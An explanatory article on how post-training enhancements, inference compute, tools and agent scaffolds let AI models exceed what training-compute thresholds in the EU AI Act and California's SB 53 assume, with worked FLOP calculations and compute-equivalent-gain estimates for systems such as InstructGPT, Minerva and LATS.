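# How post-training and inference compute weaken AI training-compute thresholds

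## What a training-compute threshold measures

A training-compute threshold is a legal line between AI models based only on the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Developers of models above the line have extra duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing for dangerous abilities. The two best-known thresholds are in the European Union and California. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" (European Commission, *Article 51*). California's SB 53 sets the line for "frontier models" at 10^26, according to the law firm Orrick in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A 2023 US executive order also used 10^26, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists it as revoked.

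Both thresholds rest on the idea that more training computation makes a model more capable, and that nothing else matters nearly as much. Techniques that come after the main training run, or that involve no training at all, have made that idea less reliable. How much less depends on which computation counts toward the threshold.

### Counting the operations

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The AI Act's definition, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, is "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". FLOP, which measure an amount of work, are easily confused with FLOP per second, which measure a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a processor that performs up to 312 trillion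 FLOP per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. Ten thousand of them would reach the European threshold in a little over five weeks. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so ten or eleven weeks is more realistic.

A shortcut for estimating a language model's training compute needs only the number of parameters and the number of tokens in the training text. Parameters, or weights, are the values inside the model that training adjusts, and a token is a word or a piece of a word. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) split 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

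The same paper sets out the usual way of getting from these two numbers to FLOP. When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition: the computer multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the product to a running total. A forward pass through a model with N parameters therefore costs about 2N FLOP per token. That is also the cost of using the finished model, which makes one such pass for every token it reads or writes. Training adds a backward pass, in which the computer works out how a small change in each parameter would have changed the model's error, so that it can adjust the parameters to make the error smaller. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because it needs derivatives both for the parameters and for the signals that travel between the model's layers. Two plus four makes six, so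 with D training tokens:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

inference compute ≈ 2 × N × number of tokens processed

Researchers still start from these figures. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) uses the factor of 6 for language models, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses the factor of 2.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters takes 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Training it on 1.67 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^24 FLOP, which is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. To reach 10^25, its developer could train the same model on ten times as much text, or make both the model and the text about 3.2 times larger. Running the model takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so an answer of a thousand tokens, around 700 words, takes 2 × 10^14. The model would have to write five billion such answers for inference to use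 as much compute as training.

That gap is typical. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) gives a rule of thumb that a single inference takes roughly the square root of the number of FLOP used in training, though this varies a good deal. For the example, the rule gives 10^12 FLOP, five times what a token actually takes. Someone with one important question can therefore use a million times the usual compute on it and still use only a five-thousandth of the training compute.

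The formulas are approximations. They hold for "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so N should be the number in use. The formulas also leave out the compute for attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. For Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) gives a fuller count that is 1.12 times 6ND for texts of 4,096 tokens. This error hardly matters when the thresholds are a factor of ten apart. Leaving out attention matters more for inference on long texts. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, attention in a model of that shape takes as much compute as everything else combined at around 49,000 tokens, so 2N gives only half the total.

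A subtler limit is that training compute combines model size and the amount of training data into one number. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include worked examples from unnamed real models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The smaller model took more compute to train but needs only about a sixth as much to generate each token. Nobody can tell from a model's training compute how much compute it needs to run, which matters once people can get better answers by using extra inference.

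### The stages of a model's life

Pre-training comes first and has usually used by far the most compute. The model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and its weights, which start as more or less random numbers, come to hold most of its general knowledge and skill. Post-training then adjusts the same weights. It includes fine-tuning, which is training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to high scores.

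After training, people use the model and its weights stay fixed. They can still improve its answers without changing the weights, by writing a better prompt, giving it tools such as a search engine or calculator, adding software that splits a job into steps (a scaffold), or using more inference compute per question. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that today's models are largely static in use because a model that keeps learning new tasks often gets worse at old ones.

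"Post-training" refers only to training, but a "post-training enhancement" is any improvement made after pre-training, including a scaffold that doesn't change the model's weights.

The amount of compute used for post-training has changed. In 2024, Heim and Koessler reported that fine-tuning usually took about 1% of pre-training compute, and at most 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. They recommended that regulators count only pre-training compute, partly because the rest made so little difference. Goemans and colleagues describe post-training since late 2024 as increasingly resource-intensive, because of reasoning models (which work through many intermediate steps before they answer) and training data generated by models. The 1% figure is still a fair guide to modest fine-tuning, but not to everything now called post-training.

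Reinforcement learning also makes training compute harder to count, because the model has to generate many answers during training. Those forward passes look just like inference, but they count as training compute because they help produce the weights. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* also separates inference during training from inference at deployment. According to the paper, rapid growth of inference at deployment could undermine measures that rely on training-compute thresholds, while the effects of more inference during training are harder to predict.

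### Why regulators chose training compute

Regulators would presumably prefer to measure danger, or failing that capability, but both are hard to measure and neither is available early. Developers can estimate training compute with a simple calculation before the run begins, because they have already decided how large a model to build and how much text to use. The European Commission therefore expects providers to make their estimate before the main pre-training run starts. Outsiders can check training compute too. Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud company can see how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the training data or the design of the model.

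A high training-compute threshold was also attractive because the cost of reaching it spares universities and start-ups from regulation. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, which they thought rather optimistic, renting the chips would cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for one of 10^26, before staff and experiments. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 records the same argument, that the bill would reach only companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training their most advanced models.

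The evidence that training compute is related to a model's ability comes from scaling laws, which are regular relations between the size of a training run and the resulting model's loss. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan and colleagues found that, when developers divide compute well between model size and data, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. The relation held across eight orders of magnitude, and models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks.

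Heim and Koessler describe a chain of imperfect correlations from compute to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk. They conclude that a threshold should serve as a first filter to pick out models for closer inspection, and should not determine what safety measures a developer must take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly describes training compute as a very imperfect proxy for risk, but relatively easy to measure. The European Commission also uses the words "imperfect proxy" when explaining a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps it decide which models are general-purpose.

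### The assumption, and three ways it can fail

Training-compute thresholds are based on the assumption that a model's training compute roughly determines what it can do. According to Goemans and colleagues, most current regulation of AI models relies on a version of this assumption, that a model's abilities depend primarily on the compute and data used to train it.

Scaling laws show that more compute improves performance among models that developers build and use in the same way. Kaplan and colleagues measured how well models predicted text straight after pre-training, with one forward pass per token and no tools. Heim and Koessler also limit the claim when they argue that a threshold is hard to evade, saying that the link between compute and performance holds "for a given model architecture and training algorithm". This evidence does not cover comparisons between models that people train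 or use quite differently after pre-training.

A training-compute threshold can work as a filter even if compute predicts capability only roughly, as long as models below the line seldom match the ones above it that worried legislators. Ansari thinks this assumption no longer holds, and calls the proposition that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". But *Beyond Training* classifies regulatory tools and reports no measurements of capability, so the claim is only as good as the studies behind it. Those studies have to show how large the gains from post-training and inference compute are. A gain equivalent to doubling training compute would make a threshold less reliable, but one equivalent to a hundredfold increase, on the tasks that matter, would make it close to useless.

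Better pre-training methods also weaken thresholds, since developers need less compute each year to reach a given loss. Heim and Koessler treat this as gradual progress across the whole field, which regulators can respond to by adjusting the threshold. Adjusting it helps less against techniques that make models with the same training compute differ in capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three such techniques.

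Some training uses little compute but improves a model a great deal. Heim and Koessler report that post-training enhancements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute (researchers call such a factor a compute-equivalent gain). Suppose the example model gets fine-tuning that uses 1% as much compute as its pre-training. Its count rises from 1.00 to 1.01 × 10^24 FLOP. If the gain were 5- to 20-fold, it would perform like a model trained with between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the upper end of that range exceeds the European threshold. The example is generous, because the range comes from work published in 2023 and includes enhancements that involve no training, and because a gain on one kind of task may not carry over to another. Still, it explains why counting fine-tuning compute, as both the European and Californian rules do, is a weak remedy, since such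 fine-tuning barely raises the total.

Extra inference compute, tools and scaffolds do not change a model's training-compute total. The developer or a customer can have the model think for longer, or generate many answers and keep the best. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training FLOP when the model answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 with enough inference compute, but gives no experiment to support the figure. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated a smaller saving for most language tasks, about a factor of ten in training compute, and more than that where a computer can easily check answers. A model's abilities therefore depend partly on how much its user is willing to spend on running it, which nobody knows when the developer has to report.

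A model can also gain ability from another model. In distillation, a developer trains a new model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). Suppose a student with 10 billion parameters trains on a trillion tokens generated by a teacher whose training took 10^26 FLOP. The student's training run takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the teacher's. The compute used to develop the teacher's ability counts toward the teacher's total, and the European Commission does not ask the student's developer to add it to the student's. How serious this gap is depends on how much of the teacher's ability the student acquires.

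These routes can reinforce each other. According to Goemans and colleagues, reinforcement learning has made models better at using extra inference compute to improve their answers, so the same training that makes the compute count less informative also makes inference compute more productive. Distillation reduces the compute needed for each token. The student in the example has a tenth of the parameters of the 100-billion-parameter model, so it can generate ten times as many tokens with the same inference compute.

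## Converting an improvement into equivalent training compute

A threshold is a number of FLOP, whereas developers report the effect of a post-training technique as points on a test. Anyone who wants to know whether the technique lets a model do the work of a bigger one while staying under the threshold has to turn points into FLOP. The usual way is the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), which Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate in four steps:

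1. Take a model with training compute C and measure its score, p, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score, p\*, of a model with the same training compute and the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute, C′, that a model without the enhancement would need to score p\*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train scores 40% on a maths test, and 50% once it has a calculator. If its developer could have reached 50% without the calculator by spending 5 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, the calculator's CEG is 5. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain. Here it is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the European threshold. In a 2026 newsletter, the research organisation Epoch AI explains the same idea with a graph of capability against training compute, on which an enhancement shifts the whole curve to the left.

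Davidson and colleagues say developers should train every model in the comparison optimally, so that C is the least compute that could have produced the score. The extra compute in step 3 has to go to general pre-training, because training on maths textbooks would be a different kind of enhancement. The ratio excludes inference compute, so a technique that gains ten points by having the model answer each question a hundred times has the same CEG as one that gains ten points with no extra inference compute. Davidson and colleagues therefore list running costs separately.

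Nearly all the difficulty is in step 3, because few researchers will train a model five times larger only to test whether it matches the smaller model with a calculator. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on scores from other papers, which usually cover only a few model sizes.

### Why many published values are lower bounds

Sometimes a small model with the enhancement outperforms a large model without it. If more compute never lowers the score, an unenhanced model would need more training compute than the large model used to match the enhanced small one. The CEG is therefore at least the large model's training compute divided by the small model's.

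Few-shot prompting, or putting a few solved examples in the prompt, is a simple case. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the 6.7-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3 did better with examples than the 175-billion-parameter version did without them. OpenAI trained both on 300 billion tokens, so the larger model, with 26 times as many parameters, took 26 times as much training compute. Davidson and colleagues therefore give the CEG as "> 26". The true figure might be much higher, but it can't be determined from these scores because there was no larger GPT-3 to compare.

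A floor of this kind depends on which models happened to exist. For chain-of-thought prompting, in which examples in the prompt lead the model to write out its reasoning, the survey gives a floor of about 9 for both school maths problems and questions about sport. The technique is unlikely to help equally with both. The figures probably match because of the sizes of Google's PaLM models, which have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and 540 divided by 62 is about 9.

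When several pairs of models meet the conditions, Davidson and colleagues generally keep the pair with the highest ratio. This is sensible if the gain is the same at every model size, because the highest lower bound is then closest to the true value. If the gain varies with size, the rule selects the size at which the enhancement appears to help most. When the enhanced model scores slightly below the larger one, they still use the ratio as a rough estimate of the CEG, but drop the "greater than" sign.

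### Estimating the missing compute with a straight line

With scores for several amounts of compute, a researcher can fit a curve and read C′ from it. The simplest curve adds a fixed number of points, b, for each tenfold increase in training compute:

score = a + b × log₁₀(C)

An enhancement worth d points then does the work of d/b tenfold increases:

CEG = 10^(d/b)

Davidson and colleagues apply this to a study by Lightman and colleagues of verifiers, which here are models that pick the best of many candidate solutions to a maths problem. Developers had usually trained verifiers on whether the final answer was right. Lightman and colleagues instead had people mark every step of the reasoning, a method called process supervision, and the score rose by about 8 points. The study also included a larger model with roughly 200 times the pre-training compute. With an ordinary verifier it scored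 72%, against 52% for the smaller one. So 200 times the compute was worth 20 points, and 8 points were worth 200^(8/20), or about 8 times the compute. (In the notation above, 200 is 2.3 tenfold increases, so b is 8.7.)

That estimate comes from a line through two points, so its perfect fit is no evidence that the relationship is linear. But the improved score of about 60% lies between the two measured scores, so the answer must be between 1 and 200 whatever the shape of the curve, as long as more compute raises the score.

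No such safeguard exists when the enhanced model scores higher than any plain model in the data. LATS, a scaffold that searches through a tree of possible actions, scored 71 on a question-answering test where a simpler scaffold scored 32. GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by 15 points on the same test, and Davidson and colleagues assumed that GPT-4 used ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. The formula then gives a CEG of 10^(39/15), or about 400, which they describe as very uncertain. OpenAI has not published either model's training compute. If the real ratio were 5, the CEG would be 66, and if it were 20, about 2,400.

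The slope has a large effect because it is in an exponent. An improvement of 10 points equals a 3.2-fold increase in compute on a test where b is 20, but a 100-fold increase where b is 5. Measurement error also matters less on steep tests. If the true improvement is between 8 and 12 points, the CEG is between 2.5 and 4 on the first test and between 40 and 250 on the second.

### What happens near the top of the scale

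Because test scores cannot exceed 100%, a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, describes them more realistically than a straight line. It is almost flat while models fail nearly every question, rises through the middle and flattens again as scores approach 100%. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fits a sigmoid to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models, finds the point on it that matches a newer model's score and reads off the compute at that point. This gives a gain of very roughly tenfold for early reasoning models. The paper could not do the same for the Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok families because they had too few models to fit a curve.

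Using a sigmoid to convert scores into compute works well in the middle of the curve but badly at the ends. If ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by ten, an increase from 50% to 51% corresponds to 4% more compute, while an increase from 98% to 99% corresponds to twice the compute, because the odds rise from 49:1 to 99:1. A perfect score would correspond to infinite compute.

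Near the ceiling, chance alone can cause large errors in the compute estimate. On a test with 200 questions, chance typically moves a score of 98% by only about one point either way, but on this curve that range spans a factor of three in compute. The range spans only a factor of 1.3 for a score of 50%, even though chance typically moves that score by about 3.5 points either way. Mistakes in the answer key add to the uncertainty because they lower the real ceiling below 100% by an amount the researcher has to guess.

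### Minerva

The hardest case in the survey is Minerva, Google's maths model. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) further trained the three PaLM models on web pages and scientific papers with the mathematical notation left intact. They then had each model answer every problem many times and took its most common answer, a method called majority voting. The tests included MATH, a set of middle-school and high-school problems, some of them very hard, and GSM8K, a set of easier word problems.

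| | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 1.5% | 4.1% |
| PaLM 62B | 4.4% | 33.0% |
| PaLM 540B | 8.8% | 56.5% |
| Minerva 8B, one answer | 14.1% | 16.2% |
| Minerva 8B, majority vote | 25.4% | 28.4% |
| CEG of fine-tuning and voting, straight-line fit | 1,200,000 | 6 |

Fine-tuning and voting together raised the smallest model's score by almost the same amount on both tests, 23.9 points on MATH and 24.3 on GSM8K. The two CEGs differ by a factor of 200,000 because the plain PaLM models improve much more slowly with scale on MATH. Going from 8 to 540 billion parameters added 52.4 points on GSM8K but only 7.3 on MATH, or about 29 and 4 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Putting those slopes into the formula gives CEGs of about 7 for GSM8K and close to a million for MATH. These are near the published values, which come from a fit to all three PaLM scores.

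A gain of 1,200,000 can't be taken literally. PaLM 8B took about 4 × 10^22 FLOP to train, so this gain would put its effective compute at around 5 × 10^28, nearly 500 times the Californian threshold, even though the model got three out of four problems wrong. Davidson and colleagues write that some of these estimates "seem implausibly high" and suspect the straight-line assumption is the cause. Epoch AI notes more generally that very large gains may imply pre-training runs that aren't possible, because not enough text exists to train on.

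The straight-line fit does seem to inflate the MATH estimate. All three PaLM scores on MATH are close to zero, where an S-curve is flat, so a line through them predicts that scores will keep rising just as slowly however much compute is added. Fitting the simplest sigmoid to the same scores gives a CEG of roughly 1,000 on MATH and 11 on GSM8K. Neither paper makes this calculation, and three models are too few to establish any curve. Still, an equally defensible curve reduces the MATH estimate by a factor of about a thousand and nearly doubles the GSM8K estimate.

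One result for MATH doesn't depend on a fitted curve. Minerva 8B, giving a single answer to each problem, scored higher than PaLM 540B, so fine-tuning alone was worth more than a 67-fold increase in training compute on that test. That gain is already very large, and the 67-fold figure is more reliable than the 1,200,000-fold estimate. Voting over 256 answers to each problem accounts for some of the difference between the two figures, but the size of that difference depends almost entirely on the choice of curve.

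### Other weaknesses, and what can be done about them

The problem with the Minerva estimate is that its baseline barely improves with scale. When a baseline is this flat, a high CEG may only mean that extra compute is a poor way to raise that score. Davidson and colleagues reply that researchers can identify flat baselines by experiment and correct or drop the estimates. The other objections are harder to resolve by excluding a few bad cases.

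A CEG applies to a family of models, which share a design and training method and differ only in scale. Comparing models from different families mixes the effect of the enhancement with the effects of their other differences. Davidson and colleagues had to do this for 2 of their 13 estimates. For one of these, they compared Orca, a version of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned on the answers of stronger models, with ChatGPT, whose training compute they guessed at.

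The gain can vary with model size even within one family, as the Minerva scores show. On GSM8K, Minerva 8B with voting scored less than PaLM 62B, so its gain was below 8. Minerva 62B with voting scored 68.5%, well above PaLM 540B, so its gain was more than 8.6. The same straight line that gives 6 for the smaller model gives around 20 for the larger one. Davidson and colleagues deal with this by reporting each gain at the scale at which it was measured and not extrapolating to larger models. This is right, but it leaves regulators without a figure for the models they care about.

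Poorly trained baselines usually make enhancements look better than they are. Google trained every PaLM model on 780 billion tokens, which is only 1.4 tokens per parameter for the largest, PaLM 540B. Later research recommended about 20. A better-trained PaLM 540B would have scored higher, so the enhancements would have looked smaller. To check how much this mattered, Davidson and colleagues re-estimated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting using a family of Anthropic models that were probably better trained. On seven tests the gain was between 1.2 and 2, far below the 9 from PaLM, partly because the new tests involved less maths, where writing out the reasoning helps most. The estimate from an eighth test, 0.05, is meaningless. It would imply that the prompting did great harm, but it arose because the larger Anthropic model scored worse than the smaller one, which made the line used in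 the formula slope downward.

Researchers also choose which tests to report, and they have more reason to include a comparison with larger models when their technique comes out ahead. InstructGPT, OpenAI's early model tuned to follow instructions, has a CEG above 3,900 when measured by how often people prefer its answers, which is what OpenAI had trained it to improve, but it gained nothing on many standard language tests. Researchers could remove this bias by choosing the tests in advance and running controlled experiments, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. They argue that the many noisy estimates in their own survey can still be informative together. Averaging reduces random error, but it can't remove a bias that affects most of the estimates in the same direction, and favourable tests and undertrained baselines both inflate the gain. However, many of the values are lower bounds, and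 some of the true gains may be much higher. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, so the typical range of 5 to 30 "for relevant benchmarks" in Epoch AI's summary of the study is best read as an indication of scale, and only for those benchmarks.

A language model on its own can't browse the web, run a program or carry out a chemistry experiment, however much compute went into training it. When a scaffold lets it do these things, C′ doesn't exist for those tasks. Davidson and colleagues therefore give no CEG for most scaffolds. They suggest comparing one scaffold with another, or using tests that a bare model can attempt, such as short programming problems. Both methods are useful, but neither measures the change from being unable to do a task to being able to do it, which is the kind of change a regulator would most want to know about.

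The last objection applies even when the CEG is measured perfectly. More pre-training makes a model better at most things, while a calculator makes it better at arithmetic. A CEG of 5 on a maths test therefore makes a model equivalent to one with five times the training compute on that test, but not in general. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that some techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting, help widely, and that people can often repeat a narrow success elsewhere, for instance by training a verifier to check laboratory instructions where an earlier one checked maths. Even a narrow gain is a serious problem if it lets a model match a much larger one at planning the synthesis of a toxin. Effective compute is best stated for a specific task every time, and never treated as a general property of the model.

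### Treating the gain as a function of compute

Work from 2025 and 2026 starts from the premise that the compute an improvement saves can depend on scale. Epoch AI's guest post *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* divides improvements in training methods into those that work at any scale and those that depend on large amounts of compute. It also measures gains by training a small version of GPT-2 with and without each improvement and comparing the compute needed to reach the same loss. Loss suits this comparison better than test scores because it falls smoothly as compute grows, while test scores can jump from near zero to near 100%.

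*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single number, the "CEG multiplier", with a function, f(C). If the old method reaches a certain loss with compute C, the new method reaches the same loss with C divided by f(C). The CEG multiplier is the value of this function at one chosen amount of compute. The function is undefined where the old method stops improving altogether, which is the same problem as the impossible task.

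The function also resolves an ambiguity that Davidson and colleagues noticed. They define the gain as the extra compute a plain model would need to match an enhanced one, but mention that it could equally be defined as the compute an enhanced model saves while matching a plain one. The two definitions give different answers when the gain changes with scale. Suppose that at 10^24 FLOP a plain model scores 30 and an enhanced one 40, and that each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to the plain model and 20 to the enhanced one. The plain model needs 10^25 FLOP to reach 40, so the gain is 10 under the first definition. The enhanced model needs 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP to reach 30, so the gain is 3.2 under the second. Both are values of f at the plain model's compute, with f(10^25) = 10 and f(10^24) = 3.2. A regulator who wants to know how small an enhanced model could be and still match a plain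 model at the European threshold needs the value of f at 10^25, and a gain measured on much smaller models may be very different.

Gundlach and colleagues measured such a function by comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. They trained small models of both kinds, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each. They estimated that no model can reduce its loss below 1.9. The loss above that level was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.093 for Transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. To reach the higher of the two loss levels they compared, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and to reach the lower one it needed 29 times as much. The difference between the fitted exponents implies that this ratio nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. Extending the curves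 to the amounts of compute that developers used in 2017 gives a ratio of about 77.

For most of the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, a single number is good enough, because reversing these four later refinements to the Transformer hardly altered the slope. The gain also depends on the baseline. For a series of ever-larger modern models, it grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2-fold when measured against ordinary Transformers. Similarly, the 8-fold gain from process supervision was measured against a baseline that already had a verifier, so it doesn't measure the gain over a bare model.

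These extrapolations are uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, at 2023 levels of compute, all the improvements since the LSTM combine to give a 3,360-fold gain. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, gives a range of 485 to 35,860. Epoch AI objected that an earlier version of the paper extended the curves about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, and that the dependence on scale might change with scale.

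The study also covers only pre-training, not reasoning models or scaffolds. For post-training enhancements, most of the evidence is still single numbers from models well below the thresholds. Even PaLM 540B, the largest model in the Minerva comparison, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a quarter of the European threshold and a fortieth of the Californian one.

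## Fine-tuning, tools and scaffolds

A pre-trained language model only continues text. To get it to answer questions, look things up or spend hours repairing a program, developers fine-tune it, connect it to other software, or build a program around it that calls it many times. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains from all these methods in 2023. Their figures are out of date, since they come from models dating from 2020 to 2023. But the survey is still useful for a sense of scale, because later experiments mostly report test scores and omit training compute.

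### Fine-tuning on instructions

Someone who types a question into a raw pre-trained model may get more questions back, because questions on web pages often come in lists. To make GPT-3 answer instead, OpenAI fine-tuned it into InstructGPT. People first wrote good responses to sample instructions, and OpenAI trained the model to predict those responses token by token, as in pre-training. People then ranked several of the model's answers, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Finally, the fine-tuned model generated more answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the fine-tuned model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

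According to Davidson and colleagues, all this took about 0.31% as much compute as pre-training, and the fine-tuned model takes no more compute to generate an answer than before. InstructGPT's gain on human preference was equivalent to increasing pre-training compute more than 3,900-fold, and its gain on some other language benchmarks was equivalent to an increase of more than 130-fold. A version of GPT-3 with 3,900 times the pre-training compute would know far more than InstructGPT did, but it might still answer a question with a list of questions. Instruction tuning seems mainly to have made GPT-3 use what it had already learned.

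This gain hardly matters when comparing current models, because nearly every model that developers offer to the public has had such training, whether it is above or below the compute threshold.

### Training a model to call tools

To call a tool, the model writes short text in an agreed format, such as the name of a calculator followed by a sum. The software running the model pauses generation, sends the sum to the calculator and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues from there. The model has to learn when a call is useful and what to write in it.

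Toolformer, a model from researchers at Meta, learned to use tools mostly from its own attempts. The researchers had a model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, and kept the ones whose results made the following words easier to predict. They then fine-tuned the model on the text with those calls left in. The tools were a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar.

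Toolformer was fine-tuned from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that took 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps of 128 passages, each 1,024 tokens long, or about 260 million tokens. By the formula 6ND, this took roughly 10^19 FLOP, which Davidson and colleagues round to 0.1% of pre-training. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, so its CEG there is above 20. Some of that gain may be unrelated to tools, because GPT-J and GPT-3 come from different model families. On question answering, Toolformer beat OPT, a 66-billion-parameter model, for a CEG above 7. On translation it showed no significant improvement, a CEG of about 1, even though it could call a translator. The survey puts the added compute per use at zero, although the calls and their results take up some tokens and the tools take some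 compute to run.

OpenAI's WebGPT was GPT-3 with a text-only web browser. People recorded 6,209 demonstrations of using the browser to answer long-form questions, and OpenAI fine-tuned the model on these for 10 to 25 million tokens. Pre-training had used 300 billion tokens, so fine-tuning added only about 0.01% to the training compute. Davidson and colleagues give a CEG of about 13 on long-form questions, based on a graph in which eight times as many demonstrations improved the answers more than an increase from 13 to 175 billion parameters did. Every model on that graph could already browse, so the figure measures the gain from more fine-tuning data, not from the browser. A higher CEG, above 220 on a test of truthfulness, also includes the gain from picking the best of several answers.

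A related technique lets the model search a database for passages similar to the text it is working on. Its CEG was above 43 on one text collection and 8 to 17 on another, but it had almost no effect on two others.

### Building an agent scaffold

An agent scaffold, often called a harness, runs the model in a loop. It sends the model a task, some standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with an action, such as a command to run. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The loop continues until the model declares the task finished or hits a limit. The simplest version, ReAct, does little more than that. Others make the model write a plan first, run several copies of it in different roles, or search through alternative courses of action.

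The loop helps because a model that answers in one pass cannot find out whether its program crashes. LATS, the search scaffold from the previous section, uses such a loop on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The model writes a program, gets the test results, notes what went wrong and tries again from the most promising attempt so far. GPT-3.5 with LATS did better than GPT-4 with a few examples in its prompt. Assuming GPT-4 took ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, the CEG is above 10. The scaffold needs no training, but it uses about 80 times as much inference compute. Unlike the HumanEval estimate, the gain of about 400 on HotpotQA, the question-answering test, rests on two data points.

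| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pre-training compute | Inference cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | > 3,900 on human preference; > 130 on some language tests; none on many | 0.31% | unchanged |
| Toolformer | > 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; > 7 on question answering; about 1 on translation | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| WebGPT | about 13 on long-form questions | about 0.01% | unchanged |
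| Text retrieval | > 43 at best; about 1 at worst | under 3.3% | up to 1.1 times |
| LATS | > 10 on HumanEval; about 400 on HotpotQA | none | about 80 times on HumanEval |

Someone with one harmful project would barely notice an 80-fold increase in compute per answer, because a single answer takes so little compute compared with training, but a company that answers millions of questions a day certainly would.

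### Two claims about stronger models

Goemans and colleagues use "systems gain" to mean the improvement from tools, elaborate prompting, scaffolds and fine-tuning for a narrow use. They leave out standard post-training, so the category would include LATS but not InstructGPT. They write that most systems built on top of a model do not meaningfully advance what AI can do. Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system, is one of the few that do. It gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's maker.

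They claim that as models improve, the systems gain from basic aids shrinks because competent models no longer need them, while the gain from complex systems can grow because only a competent model can use them. Their example of a growing gain is a scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in autumn 2025. This case is worrying, but it doesn't establish a trend on its own.

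The two claims have opposite consequences for a training-compute threshold. If scaffolds help weak models most, they bring models below the threshold closer in capability to those above it. If scaffolds help strong models most, they widen the gap and the threshold separates the two groups better than before, although the models below it still become more capable than legislators may have assumed.

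### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

The largest recent effect was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and their score depends on how few actions they need compared with people. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

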